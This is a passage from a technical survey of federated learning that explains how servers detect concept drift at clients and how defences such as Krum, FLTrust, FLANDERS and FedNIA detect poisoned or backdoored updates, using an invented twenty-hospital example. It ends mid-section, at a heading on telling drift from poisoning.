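The operator doesn't need to know the size of the drift in advance. The best allowance for a rise of $\delta$ is $k = \delta/2$, which would be 0.75 for hospital 7. If the operator uses that value and lowers $h$ to about 3.5 to keep the same rate of false alarms, the delay falls only from 5.7 rounds to 5.3.

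Watching many signals in one chart has a larger drawback because it can slow detection. Chen and colleagues simulated such a chart, set to raise a false alarm every 200 rounds. It detected a shift with a combined size of one standard deviation in about 10 rounds with two signals and 27 with twenty. If the drift affects only one of the twenty signals, the other nineteen add only noise.

### A loss that falls during training

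These figures assume that the readings are independent and normally distributed, with a known mean and standard deviation. Training data from a live federation will probably violate all of these assumptions to some extent. If a hospital tests the model on the same images every round, for example, a high loss in one round makes a high loss in the next more likely. Bourazas shows that a correlation of 0.5 between successive readings causes a chart designed to raise a false alarm every 200 rounds to raise one every 38.

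The same chart also raises an alarm after about 15 rounds when the standard deviation of the readings doubles but their mean stays the same. The standard deviation could double at a hospital that has only a quarter of the usual number of test images one week.

The most serious problem is that the loss is supposed to fall. Suppose hospital 7's loss decreases by 0.02 standard deviations per round as the model improves. By round 100 it is 2 standard deviations below the original mean, and a drift that raises it by 1.5 only brings it back to −0.5. For readings with that average, the formula gives one alarm in about 113,000 rounds, or 13 years. The chart is therefore useless for detecting this drift, even though the model suddenly works much worse than it did the day before.

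The standard remedy is to chart the difference between the loss and a prediction of it. A simple prediction is a moving baseline that gives recent rounds more weight:

$$\hat L_t = (1-\lambda)\,\hat L_{t-1} + \lambda L_{t-1}, \qquad x_t = \frac{L_t - \hat L_t}{\sigma}$$

where $\sigma$ is now the standard deviation of the differences. With $\lambda = 0.1$, a steady fall of 0.02 standard deviations per round shifts the readings by only −0.2, however long training lasts.

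But the baseline also follows the drift. After a jump of 1.5, the successive readings average 1.5, 1.35, 1.22 and so on, because each round moves the baseline a tenth of the way towards the new level. Without noise, $S_t$ peaks at about 4.8, just short of the threshold, and then declines. A sensible precaution is to stop updating the baseline while the sum is well above zero.

Alternatively, the operator can subtract the median change in loss across all hospitals. This removes the common effect of training, but it also removes any drift that affects most of the hospitals at once.

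### Page-Hinkley, DDM and ADWIN

Software for data streams usually includes three other detectors, which differ mainly in how they establish what is normal.

The Page-Hinkley test is a CUSUM that uses the running mean of all readings so far instead of a fixed $\mu$. It needs no separate calibration period, but it assumes the mean is constant before the drift. If the loss is falling, the running mean stays far above the current readings, and the test has the same weakness as a fixed baseline.

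DDM, the Drift Detection Method, uses wrong answers and so needs labels. After $i$ examples with an error rate of $p_i$, it computes the standard error $s_i = \sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)/i}$, and it keeps the values $p_{\min}$ and $s_{\min}$ from the point at which $p_i + s_i$ was lowest. It signals drift when

$$p_i + s_i \ge p_{\min} + 3 s_{\min}$$

and gives a warning at two standard errors. DDM relies on independent errors and an error rate that stays level or falls when the data are stable, so it copes with a model that is improving. Its weakness is that $p_i$ averages over the whole history. If the error rate jumps from 10% to 20% after 1,000 examples, DDM needs roughly 240 more to signal drift. After 10,000 examples it needs about 640.

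ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, keeps a window of recent readings and tries different ways of splitting it into an older part with $n_0$ readings and a newer part with $n_1$. If the two means differ by more than

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{n_0}+\frac{1}{n_1}\right)\ln\frac{4(n_0+n_1)}{\alpha}}$$

it drops the older part. The readings have to be independent and lie between 0 and 1, and $\alpha$ controls the rate of false alarms. In this simple form, the test is very cautious. With $\alpha = 0.05$, 100 old accuracy readings and 6 new ones, the means would have to differ by 0.89. (Practical versions use a tighter bound that depends on the variance.) ADWIN suits a client that feeds it thousands of individual predictions better than a server that gets one number an hour.

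### Why the average over all clients can stay flat

A single chart on the average loss of all twenty hospitals would be convenient but slow to detect drift at one of them. If hospital 7's loss rises by 1.5 standard deviations, the average rises by only a twentieth of that amount. Averaging also reduces the noise, by a factor of $\sqrt{20}$ if the hospitals' noise is independent, so the average rises by $1.5/\sqrt{20} \approx 0.34$ of its own standard deviations. The same CUSUM then takes about 85 rounds to detect the drift, compared with 5.7 when it runs on hospital 7's loss alone.

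Charting the average loss works better for detecting a small drift that all hospitals share. If every hospital's loss rises by 0.3 standard deviations, a chart for one hospital takes about 104 rounds to detect the drift, while a chart of the average takes 6.6. An operator with named clients should therefore keep both kinds of chart.

Casado, Lema and colleagues (2021), in *Concept drift detection and adaptation for federated and continual learning*, distinguish local drift at one client from global drift, which changes the combined distribution of all clients. A local drift need not cause a global one, and they suggest that the operator can then disregard it for the shared model's purposes. But they note that the shared model may perform poorly for the client that drifted. This would be a serious problem for a hospital that uses the model on patients. Their own method avoids the issue by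 assuming that all clients drift in the same way at the same time.

Changes in different clients can also cancel out in the average. In *Explainable Federated Learning*, Jagtani, Ropinski and Kasneci simulated a drift after round 20 that made one input feature more important for some clients. The feature's average importance barely changed, because its importance rose for a drifted client and fell sharply for one whose data were stable. The drift was visible only in the spread between clients.

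They therefore compare whole distributions. In each round, the server takes the losses $T(t)$ of all clients and compares them with the losses $R(t)$ from the previous $w$ rounds:

$$\text{RDS}(t) = \frac{W_1\bigl(R(t), T(t)\bigr)}{\text{Std}\bigl(R(t)\bigr) + \epsilon}$$

where $W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The score doesn't depend on which client sent which loss, so it would also work with phones that have no identifiers. A calibration period provides the threshold. The alarm requires several high scores in a row, and the reference window stays frozen while such a streak lasts.

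In tests on six datasets, this detector achieved an average F1 score of 0.97 (F1 combines missed drifts and false alarms, and 1 is perfect) with a delay of 1.9 rounds. CUSUM scored 0.78 with a delay of 3.0, Page-Hinkley 0.57, and ADWIN 0.28. The comparison is weaker evidence against the classical methods than it looks, because Jagtani and colleagues ran them only on the average loss and didn't try a CUSUM for each client. The tests also used only four to ten clients, and the manuscript still has placeholders where some citations belong.

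The distance does not solve the problem of dilution either. If one loss out of twenty rises and the others do not change, $W_1$ equals the change in the average. It is larger than that change only when some losses rise and others fall. A streak can begin only in a round when the average loss has increased, so a drift that leaves the average flat cannot start a streak until the average happens to rise.

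### Errors and data as evidence

A client can look for drift in the model's errors or in the data. Düsing and Cimiano (2024), in *Monitoring Concept Drift in Continuous Federated Learning Platforms*, applied both approaches to a platform that lets new clients join after training has started. Data-based methods were more precise about when drift first occurred, while error-based methods were better at identifying when the joint model stopped benefiting. At Hospital 7, a test on image noise would show when the scanner arrived, and the operator could use the loss to check whether the new images are a problem for the model.

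ShiftEx, the system in *Shift Happens*, uses data statistics. Each client divides its data into windows of fixed duration and compares each window with the one before. For the inputs it computes the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the two sets of embeddings. With a similarity function $\kappa$, embeddings $u, u'$ from the old window and $v, v'$ from the new one,

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[\kappa(u,u')] + \mathbb{E}[\kappa(v,v')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[\kappa(u,v)]$$

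The embedding score is zero if the two windows have the same distribution, and it grows when embeddings resemble others from their own window more than those from the other window. The client compares label histograms using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It then sends both scores to the server with summaries of its embeddings and labels.

ShiftEx leaves out real drift because it is hard to detect without labels. If radiologists adopt a stricter criterion for pneumonia, the images don't change, so the input test detects nothing. The label histogram may change, but a fall in pneumonia cases at the end of winter could equally cause that.

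Peng and Tang designed FedDAA to make this distinction because it trains clients with real drift on their current data only. Each client averages the model's outputs over all its examples of each class. With $R$ classes, this gives an $R \times R$ matrix, called the prototype. The server groups all clients' prototypes using k-means, an algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest of several centres, and chooses the number of groups that best separates the prototypes. Each client then finds the centres closest to its previous and current prototypes. If these centres differ, FedDAA classifies the client as having real drift.

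FedDAA improved accuracy over earlier methods by 8.52% on Fashion-MNIST (small images of clothing), and by 7.84% on CIFAR-10 and 8.31% on CIFAR-100 (both sets of everyday images). These figures support the system as a whole, but it is less clear whether a prototype can separate the types of drift. A prototype is the average output for a class and doesn't depend on how common the class is, so it correctly stays the same when the share of pneumonia patients changes. But it also depends on what the images of that class look like.

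Suppose the model gives X-rays labeled "pneumonia" an average probability of 0.80 for the disease. If the radiologists stop using that label for the mildest 30 of 100 such X-rays, to which the model gave 0.60 on average, the average for the remaining 70 rises to 0.89. Now suppose instead that the criterion stays the same, but a new scanner makes the model less certain and the average falls to 0.60. The scanner change is virtual drift, but it moves the prototype more than the change in criterion, which is real drift. FedDAA may therefore misclassify hospital 7's new scanner as a change in diagnosis and discard images that are still useful.

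Once there is an alarm, it helps to know which inputs are responsible. Jagtani and colleagues use SAGE, a method that estimates how much each feature contributes to the model's performance. It replaces the values of some features with random draws from a background dataset and measures how much the loss increases. The contribution $\phi_j$ of feature $j$ is its average effect over all combinations of the other features, and the contributions add up to the total improvement:

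$$\sum_j \phi_j = L_{\text{baseline}} - L_{\text{model}}$$

where $L_{\text{baseline}}$ is the loss when all features are random. Each client does this calculation on its own data, and the server averages the results.

To find the drifted feature, Jagtani and colleagues ranked features by how much their contribution had changed. They scored each ranking by the reciprocal of the drifted feature's position, so first place counts 1 and second place 0.5. Simply comparing the average contribution before and after the drift scored 0.81, compared with 0.66 for their own distributional score, but it reached only 0.33 on one credit dataset. The calculation also takes a lot of computation, so clients postpone it until the loss looks suspicious. Single pixels would make poor features for X-rays, but if a model uses age, temperature and blood values, the ranking could show which of them changed.

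### Evidence in the updates

Some methods look for drift in the updates that clients already send, so they need no additional reports. *Flash* (Panchal, Choudhary and colleagues, 2023) uses the size of the updates, because a model needs larger changes to fit data it hasn't seen before. The size is informative only if clients train until the model fits, rather than for a fixed number of passes, so each client stops when another pass no longer reduces its validation loss by enough.

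The server averages the updates to get $\Delta$ and keeps a running average $v$ of its squared values, parameter by parameter. It then compares the latest squares with their recent level:

$$\lVert \Delta^2 - v \rVert$$

In an experiment on CIFAR-10, this quantity jumped when the researchers introduced drift in round 2,000. Flash responds by taking larger steps for as long as the disparity is high, so that the shared model adapts faster, but it doesn't raise an alarm. At the onset of drift, Flash's accuracy fell 1.48 to 2.99% further than that of an ideal method given advance information about the drift. For the best competing methods, the extra drop was 3.15 to 9.22%.

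Flash is for drift that affects all clients together. It uses the average update, so it has the dilution problem described above, and a single hospital's new scanner would have little effect on that average. An unusually large malicious update could also make the server take larger steps when it should take smaller ones.

*Concept Drift Detection in Federated Networked Systems* (2021) examines each client's update separately. In each round, the server reduces every update to a few numbers using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the updates vary most. It then groups the results with k-means and measures the distance between the groups' centres. A large distance means that one of the groups has drifted. In an experiment with four drifted clients, four principal components were enough to identify exactly those four.

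The paper proposes the method for transport systems and leaves larger networks, deeper models and tasks with more than two classes to future work. In a network of hospitals, I would expect the main difficulty to be lasting differences between the hospitals, since k-means might separate hospital 3, the children's hospital, from the others in every round.

 Comparing each update with the same client's earlier ones would reduce this problem.

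### Regrouping clients and separate models

After detecting drift, the server can have clients retrain on current data only, or speed up learning, as Flash does. If it keeps a single model, however, that model has to serve clients whose data now conflict. The server can instead train several models and decide which client uses which, as FedDAA does with one model for each group of clients.

Jothimurugesan and colleagues took this approach earlier with FedDrift. At each time step, every client tests all existing models on its new data. If $\ell_{c,m}^{(t)}$ is the loss of model $m$ at client $c$, the client signals a new kind of drift when

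$$\min_m \ell_{c,m}^{(t)} > \min_m \ell_{c,m}^{(t-1)} + \delta$$

where $\delta$ is now a fixed tolerance. The minimum matters, because a client whose data have come to resemble another group's can simply switch to that group's model. Only a client that no existing model fits gets a new one.

Several clients may have drifted in the same way, so FedDrift then looks for models to merge. Let $L_{ij}$ be the loss of model $i$ on data from group $j$. The distance between two groups is the larger of the losses in performance when they exchange models:

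$$D(i,j) = \max(L_{ij} - L_{ii},\; L_{ji} - L_{jj},\; 0)$$

The server merges the closest groups until all remaining distances are at least $\delta$. It repeats this at every time step because two new models for the same kind of data may need some training before they become similar.

On the satellite images from five world regions, FedDrift reached an average accuracy of 64.84%, against 58.88% for the best baseline. When Africa's data changed in 2014, FedDrift switched the region to a model it had created for Oceania, then gave it a separate model two years later. On a handwritten-digit dataset with four kinds of data, FedDrift reached 93.80%, close to the 94.30% of a method that was given the correct groups. On one synthetic dataset, however, a simpler grouping method did slightly better.

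The drift test is basic, as Jothimurugesan and colleagues acknowledge. It compares only two successive time steps, so a loss that rises by a little less than $\delta$ each time never triggers it. A CUSUM for each client would detect this gradual rise. FedDrift also needs every client to participate in every round, and it sends one client's local model to all the others, which hospitals may not accept.

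*FIELDING* (Li, Avdiukhin et al., 2024) is aimed at larger networks. When a client detects drift, it sends the server a new summary of its data, by default the share of each label, and the server moves it to the nearest group. If this shifts any group's centre by more than a third of the average distance between centres, the server regroups all clients from scratch. This keeps the groups up to date after a large drift without disrupting other clients after every small one.

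Fielding improved final accuracy by 1.9 to 5.9 percentage points on three datasets of real images. Li and colleagues also tested it with 5,078 clients and synthetic drift. In most rounds, regrouping all drifted clients gave 1.5 to 4% better accuracy than regrouping only those selected for training. In a test with 50 clients on the satellite images, Fielding's final accuracy was 2.5% higher than FedDrift's. According to Jothimurugesan and colleagues, the drift in those images is specifically in the labels, so the test suited Fielding, which compares label shares.

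Neither label shares nor average embeddings capture a change in the relation between inputs and labels. Fielding can use gradients to capture such a change, but in one experiment this took about 117 seconds of communication and 50 seconds of computing per client. That is a long time for a phone, but not for a hospital that has an hour for each round.

ShiftEx also maintains several models, called experts. It groups clients with similar embeddings and gives each group an existing expert if one matches, or trains a new one if not. It was 5.5 to 12.9 percentage points more accurate than the methods it was compared with, and it adapted 22 to 95% faster. Keeping old experts is particularly useful for drift that recurs with the seasons.

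Training more models leaves less data for each. If hospital 7 gets its own model in round 105, that model does not learn from the other nineteen hospitals' data, although their radiologists still diagnose pneumonia in the same way. A separate model is easier to justify once several hospitals have bought the new scanner.

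## Detecting poisoned updates

A poisoned update damages the model as soon as the server merges it, so most defenses score every update in the round in which it arrives. The server then drops suspicious updates or gives them less weight. It computes the score by comparing the update with other clients' updates, the same client's earlier updates, a reference that the server trusts, or a model's behavior on test inputs. Each comparison depends on an assumption that does not hold in some federations. Most published results come from the methods' designers, so independent benchmarks deserve more weight than the figures in the original papers.

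### Comparison with the other clients

The oldest approach assumes that honest updates resemble each other. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that no rule that combines updates linearly, such as federated averaging, tolerates even one Byzantine client, meaning a client that may send anything because of a fault or an attack. They proposed Krum, which selects a single update instead of averaging them.

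The operator first has to assume a maximum number $f$ of Byzantine clients among the $n$ in the round. For each update, the server computes the squared distance to every other update and adds up the $n-f-2$ smallest:

$$s_k = \sum_{j \in N_k} \lVert \Delta_k - \Delta_j \rVert^2$$

where $N_k$ is the set of those nearest neighbours. The update with the lowest score becomes the round's change to the shared model. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) gives the condition $n \ge 2f+3$, so twenty hospitals can allow for at most eight attackers and five hospitals for one.

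With the five updates from the invented example and one assumed attacker, each score is the sum of two squared distances:

| Hospital | Update | Nearest neighbours and squared distances | Krum score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1.0, 0.1) | B 0.02, C 0.05 | 0.07 |
| B | (0.9, 0.0) | A 0.02, C 0.05 | 0.07 |
| C | (1.1, −0.1) | A 0.05, B 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Hospital 7 | (0.6, 0.9) | A 0.80, B 0.90 | 1.70 |
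| Hospital 12 | (−0.8, 0.3) | Hospital 7 2.32, B 2.98 | 5.30 |

Krum would use the update from A or B and ignore the other four. That is safe but wasteful, so people usually prefer Multi-Krum, which averages several of the lowest-scoring updates. If the server keeps four updates here, it drops only hospital 12, and the average is (0.90, 0.23). If it keeps three, it also drops hospital 7, which is honest, and the average becomes (1.00, 0.00). The second parameter then doesn't change, although the new scanner may require it to.

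Krum's guarantee also limits how much honest clients may differ. The proof requires the average honest gradient to be more than $\kappa$ times as long as the typical distance of honest gradients from that average, where

$$\kappa^2 = 2(n-f) + \frac{2f\,\bigl[(f+1)(n-f-1) - 1\bigr]}{n-2f-2}$$

For twenty hospitals, $\kappa$ is about 6.5 with one attacker and 28 with eight. In the five-hospital example it is 4.2, but the average of the honest updates is only about twice as long as their typical distance from it, so the proof doesn't cover this case, even though Krum chooses well. In *Byzantine Machine Learning*, Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) gave the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust. Their bounds for Multi-Krum are never worse than those for Krum, and are better in realistic settings.

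Krum can select a bad update if too many clients are bad. Suppose hospital C has the same software fault as hospital 12 and sends the same update. Two faults among five clients violate Krum's condition. With $f=2$, each score contains only one distance, so the two faulty updates score zero and Krum selects one of them. A variant from *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) uses $n-f-1$ neighbours and works as long as fewer than half the clients are faulty. The two faulty updates then score 2.32, while A, B and hospital 7 score 0.82, 0.92 and 1.70. No such adjustment helps when most clients are dishonest, because the honest updates are then the outliers.

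FLAME, a 2022 defence against backdoors, compares the directions of updates instead. It clusters the updates by their pairwise cosines and keeps a cluster that contains more than half of the clients. According to the summary in *FedNIA* (Hallaji, Razavi-Far and Saif, 2025), it also clips updates and adds noise, which can reduce the effect of a backdoor that the clustering misses. In the example, A, B and C have cosines of at least 0.98 with each other, while hospital 7's highest cosine is 0.63, so FLAME would probably exclude hospital 7 along with hospital 12. Like Krum, FLAME needs an honest majority, and it is poorly suited to a federation in which many honest clients have unusual data.

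### Why label flipping and backdoors are harder to detect

Hospital 12's update is easy to detect in this example because it points almost directly away from the others. A client that reverses its update or adds large random numbers also stands out. Label flipping and most backdoor attacks are harder to detect because the client runs the normal training program. Most of its examples may be correct, and these pull its update in the same direction as the other clients' updates.

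Suppose correct labels would give hospital 12 the same update as hospital A, (1.0, 0.1), and entirely flipped labels would give the opposite. If 10% of the labels are wrong, one training step gives

$$0.9\,(1.0,\ 0.1) + 0.1\,(-1.0,\ -0.1) = (0.8,\ 0.08)$$

This update has exactly the same direction as A's and is only 20% shorter. Its Krum score is 0.06, lower than C's, and hospital 7 now has the highest score, 1.51. If Multi-Krum keeps four updates, it would drop hospital 7's honest update and keep the poisoned one.

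A backdoor can be just as hard to notice in the shared model. In *STAR-FL*, Tabassum and Wu (2026) trained a clothing classifier with 20 clients, half of which took part in each round. Six clients were attackers, which put a small plus sign in the corner of their sandal images and labelled them as sneakers. The attack success rate is the share of marked sandals that the model classifies as sneakers.

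| Method of combining updates | Accuracy on clean images | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging, no attack | 92.5% | – |
| Federated averaging | 92.3% | 100% |
| Trimmed mean | 92.3% | 99.5% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 91.3% | 77.4% |
| STAR-FL | 90.0% | 3.6% |

The attack succeeded every time under federated averaging but reduced accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, which an operator would hardly notice. The trimmed mean, which discards the most extreme values of each parameter before averaging, made almost no difference. Rules of this kind limit extreme values, but an attacker can plant a backdoor without using any.

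### Comparison with the client's own past

If the server compares a client's update with that client's earlier ones, data that are always unusual, such as the children's hospital's, are less of a problem.

FLDetector, a method from 2022, predicts a client's next update from its last one and the movement of the shared model:

$$\hat\Delta_k^t = \Delta_k^{t-1} + H_t\,(w_t - w_{t-1})$$

Here $H_t$ is an estimate of how updates change as the model's parameters change, which the server computes from earlier rounds. For each client, the server measures the distance between the predicted and actual updates, normalises it across clients and averages it over several rounds. It then flags clients whose distances stay large as suspects. This works best if the same clients are malicious throughout. The server uses the same $H_t$ for every client, which is a rough approximation when their data differ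 a lot.

Gabrielli, Belli and colleagues (2023), in *Protecting Federated Learning from Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks*, proposed a filter called FLANDERS that forecasts all clients together. Let $\Theta_t$ be a matrix with one column for each client's model and one row for each parameter. The forecast is

$$\hat\Theta_t = A\,\Theta_{t-1}\,B$$

The matrix $A$ captures how parameters affect one another from one round to the next, and $B$ does the same for clients. Each round proceeds as follows:

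1. The server fits $A$ and $B$ to the last few rounds by least squares, alternately holding one fixed and solving for the other.
2. It forecasts the current models and measures how far each client's actual model is from its forecast.
3. It keeps the $k$ clients with the smallest distances and merges their models.
4. Before fitting again, it replaces each discarded column with an earlier model from the same client or with the shared model.

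The replacement prevents a poisoned model from becoming part of the baseline, so an attacker who continues in the next round still stands out. It could also make the server repeatedly flag honest drift. If the server discards hospital 7's first update after the scanner change, the hospital's later updates may also look wrong, because the forecast still uses models trained on the old scanner's data.

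For a model with a million parameters, $A$ would have $10^{12}$ entries. The experiments therefore use a random sample of 500 parameters.

In the later version of the work, *Securing Federated Learning against Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks*, 100 clients trained for 50 rounds on four image datasets. When 20% of the clients were attackers, FLANDERS identified all of them without a false alarm under three of four model-poisoning attacks. Under the fourth, only 13% of the clients it flagged on two datasets were attackers, compared with the 20% expected from picking clients at random. FLDetector scored close to 20% everywhere, but it isn't designed for attackers who are randomly reselected every round, as they were here.

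The perfect scores also call for some caution. Precision (the share of flagged clients that are attackers) equals recall (the share of attackers that the filter flags) in every result. Unless both are zero, this happens only when the filter flags as many clients as there are attackers. It looks as if the researchers set $k$ to the true number of honest clients, which no operator knows. None of the four attacks involved bad training data, so the results provide little evidence about label flipping. Attackers who know which detector a server uses can also adapt to it and make it less effective. Against fully informed attackers, federated averaging reached an accuracy of 0.25 on one dataset without FLANDERS and only 0.10 with it.

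All these methods need clients that return often. If a client has no recent history, FLANDERS compares it with the current shared model, which is a much cruder test. Gabrielli and colleagues therefore consider FLANDERS better suited to organisations than to thousands or millions of phones.

STAR-FL combines a client's history with a comparison between clients. For the comparison, the server reduces the last-layer updates to two dimensions with principal component analysis and divides them into two clusters. It flags the cluster whose members are more similar to each other, on the theory that attackers share a goal while honest clients have varied data. This assumption is the opposite of Krum's. In the five-hospital example, where one attacker acts alone, the rule would flag the honest hospitals.

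The server keeps a moving average $R_k$ of each client's updates and computes the cosine between $R_k$ and the client's latest update. It then groups clients with similar cosines and treats the smaller group as suspect. The main experiments suit this test because the attackers poison only every third round, which makes their updates inconsistent. An honest client whose data have just changed would also look inconsistent.

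Tabassum and Wu give two conflicting rules for combining the two tests. In the text, the server removes a client only if both tests flag it, but in the pseudocode one flag is enough, because the server keeps only clients that pass both. Which rule is used could determine whether hospital 7 stays in training after its scanner change.

STAR-FL then applies a third defence to the clients that remain. For each parameter $j$, the server adds up the signs of the updates. If the clients agree clearly enough, it applies the average change, and otherwise it applies the change in reverse:

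$$\eta_j = \begin{cases} \eta & \text{if } \bigl|\sum_k \operatorname{sign}(\Delta_{k,j})\bigr| > \delta \\ -\eta & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With ten clients and $\delta = 3$, at least seven must agree if none of their changes is zero. Reversing disputed changes counters a small group of attackers. On CIFAR-10, STAR-FL reduced the attack success rate from 77.5% to 4.1%, but accuracy fell from 78.1% to 72.6%. Honest clients also disagree with one another, which may explain part of this loss.

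When only 10% of clients were attackers, the sign rule alone did better on the clothing images than the full system, with an attack success rate of 1.3% instead of 2.3%. But an operator can't use the sign rule to identify the responsible client, and Tabassum and Wu don't report how often the two detection tests flag the right clients. With more heterogeneous clients and 30% attackers, the attack success rate on the clothing images rose to 20.1%. Tabassum and Wu had already changed the clustering for such data by letting the number of clusters vary and omitting a step that rejects outliers.

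A much simpler approach is to monitor only the loss that each client reports. In FL-LTD, which Bhaskar, Minimol and Binu (2026), in *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection*, developed, the server computes the relative change between successive rounds:

$$c_k^t = \frac{\lvert L_k^t - L_k^{t-1}\rvert}{L_k^{t-1} + \epsilon}$$

where $L_k^t$ is the client's average training loss and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. It flags a client if $c_k^t$ exceeds an upper threshold, or if it is below a lower threshold while the loss is still high. The second condition might catch hospital 12, since random label flips may keep the loss from falling. A flag sets a counter to $M$, the counter drops by one in every round without a new flag, and the client has a reduced weight until it reaches zero.

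Suppose hospital 7's loss jumps from 0.30 to 0.45 in round 100, a relative change of 0.5, and then changes slowly. If the jump exceeds the upper threshold and $M$ is 5, the hospital returns to full weight in round 105. That is reasonable for honest drift, but a poisoned client whose loss jumps once and then falls normally would return just as quickly.

Bhaskar and colleagues tested FL-LTD only on handwritten digits, with five clients and 20 rounds. One client misreported its loss. Final accuracy was 0.84 with FL-LTD and 0.41 with federated averaging. Federated averaging doesn't use the reported loss, so the false figure can't by itself have caused the lower accuracy, and the paper doesn't explain what did. The experiment doesn't establish that FL-LTD detects poisoned data.

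### Comparison with a trusted reference

A reference that attackers can't touch removes the need for an honest majority, at least in principle. The best-known example is FLTrust, which Cao and colleagues published in 2021. Rassou and Gonzalez (2026), in *FoggyTrust*, describe how it works. The server collects a small, clean dataset of about 100 examples, and in every round it trains on them and computes its own update $\Delta_0$. Each client's trust score is the cosine between its update and the server's, with negative values set to zero:

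$$\tau_k = \max\bigl(0,\ \cos(\Delta_k, \Delta_0)\bigr)$$

The server rescales all updates to the length of its own, so that nobody gains influence by sending a long one, and averages them by trust score:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{1}{\sum_k \tau_k}\sum_k \tau_k\,\frac{\lVert\Delta_0\rVert}{\lVert\Delta_k\rVert}\,\Delta_k$$

If the server's own update in the invented example is (1.0, 0.0), hospitals A, B and C have trust scores of almost exactly 1, hospital 7 has 0.55 and hospital 12 has 0. The combined update is (0.93, 0.13). Hospital 7 still contributes, which it wouldn't if Multi-Krum kept only three updates.

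But the scores depend on the quality of the server's examples. If all of them came from the new scanner and the server's update matched hospital 7's, A, B and C would score 0.63, 0.55 and 0.48. Hospital 7 would then have about twice the weight of hospital C.

Rassou and Gonzalez observed a failure of this kind with wildlife photographs from a semi-desert, a savanna and a grassland, with ten clients in each. Under a model-poisoning attack, FLTrust's accuracy fell from 0.64 to 0.43. Federated averaging without a defence was more accurate than FLTrust, both with and without the attack. Their system, FoggyTrust, gives each group of similar clients a separate trusted dataset, and its accuracy fell only from 0.65 to 0.60. They trained for just 200 iterations, and in another experiment they could not reproduce the high accuracy that FLTrust's developers had reported on CIFAR-10.

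A hospital network could apply the same idea with one reference set for adults and one for children, but each set would need enough examples. When Rassou and Gonzalez divided 100 handwritten digits among ten groups instead of giving each group 100, accuracy without an attack fell from 0.96 to 0.79.

Raza, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Using Anomaly Detection to Detect Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning Applications*, also rely on trusted data, but they look inside the client's model instead of comparing updates. A trusted component of the server works through these steps:

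1. It splits a public dataset into a training and a test part, and trains a reference model on the training part.
2. For each training example, it records the input, the activations of the reference model's last convolutional layer (the values that this layer computes) and the probability of the correct class.
3. It trains a one-class support vector machine on these records. This is a classifier that learns a boundary around normal examples and treats anything outside as an anomaly.
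4. It runs the public test examples through each client's model, makes the same kind of records, and computes the percentage $h_k$ that the classifier considers anomalous.
5. It rejects the client's update if

$$h_k > h_{\text{test}} + \lvert h_{\text{test}} - h_{\text{train}}\rvert$$

$h_{\text{train}}$ and $h_{\text{test}}$ are the reference model's own percentages on the two parts of the public data. In an experiment on recognising human activities from motion sensors, $h_{\text{test}}$ was 20% and differed from $h_{\text{train}}$ by 10 percentage points, so the threshold was 30%. The two honest clients stayed below 24%, while the attacker's values ranged from 81% to 100% across four data-poisoning and four model-poisoning attacks.

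The results on heart recordings were less clear-cut. When the attacker swapped the labels of two of the five classes, its anomaly rate was 47.7% against a threshold of 25%. One honest client's rate reached 22.1%. The method's decisions were all still correct, but there were only three clients, one of them malicious, and the attacks were severe. As Raza and colleagues acknowledge, the method doesn't detect small amounts of poison. It also fails when real data change faster than the public dataset. After a network-wide change of scanners, the operator would have to update the reference before trusting any alarm.

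### Tests of the model's behaviour

Clients can test a merged update on their own data. In BaFFLe, a method from 2020, the server merges the updates into a candidate model and, before adopting it, sends it to randomly selected clients along with several recently accepted models. Each client measures every model's error rate for each class on its own data. If the change in error rates from the last accepted model to the candidate is unusual compared with earlier changes, the client votes to reject the candidate. The server discards the candidate if enough clients vote to reject it.

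With ten hospitals voting and five votes needed to reject, one dishonest hospital can't block training. A hospital whose own data have just drifted can still vote sensibly, since it tests all the models on the same current images. However, the vote is on the merged model, so it doesn't identify the client responsible, and a rejection discards the honest updates too. BaFFLe fails if dishonest clients control enough votes. Like a test on server-held data, it can also miss a backdoor if none of the test images contain the trigger.

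FedNIA does without test data altogether. In each round, the server generates 100 inputs of pure random noise and runs them through the shared model and every client's model. It averages the activations of each neuron over these inputs. An autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, learns to reproduce the averages from the shared model. The server then passes each client's averages through the autoencoder and records the reconstruction error $e_k$. A client whose model processes the noise in an unusual way should have a large error. The server removes every client with

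$$e_k > \bar e + \lambda\,\sigma_e$$

where $\bar e$ and $\sigma_e$ are the mean and standard deviation of all clients' errors in the round, and $\lambda$ is 2 by default.

Hallaji and colleagues tested FedNIA on three image datasets with 50 clients, up to 20% of which were attackers using corrupted images, flipped labels or backdoors. FedNIA ranked first for every type of attack, but its lead was not always statistically significant, particularly over FLAME for label flipping. They leave extreme imbalance between clients' data to future work.

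The attackers' own errors raise the mean and standard deviation that set the threshold, a limitation that matters in small federations. Hallaji and colleagues justify the rule with Cantelli's inequality, by which at most $1/(1+\lambda^2)$ of a distribution can lie $\lambda$ or more standard deviations above its mean. Applied to the errors in a single round, the same inequality limits how many clients the rule can remove, which with $\lambda = 2$ is always fewer than a fifth. In the test with ten attackers among 50 clients, at least one attacker must have passed the filter in every round. With twenty hospitals, FedNIA can remove at most three per round, and with five it can never remove any. Lowering $\lambda$ to 1 raises the limit to half of the clients, but Hallaji and colleagues found that this also caused considerably more false alarms.

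## Deciding whether an anomaly is drift or poisoning

A high anomaly score means that an update is unusual, but the operator still has to find out why. In the invented example, hospitals 7 and 12 both send unusual updates from round 100. The model should learn from hospital 7's new images, because they come from patients it should serve, but not from hospital 12's false labels. If the operator confuses the two, the model either learns the attacker's errors or becomes less suitable for an honest hospital's patients.

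### Why the updates alone are not enough

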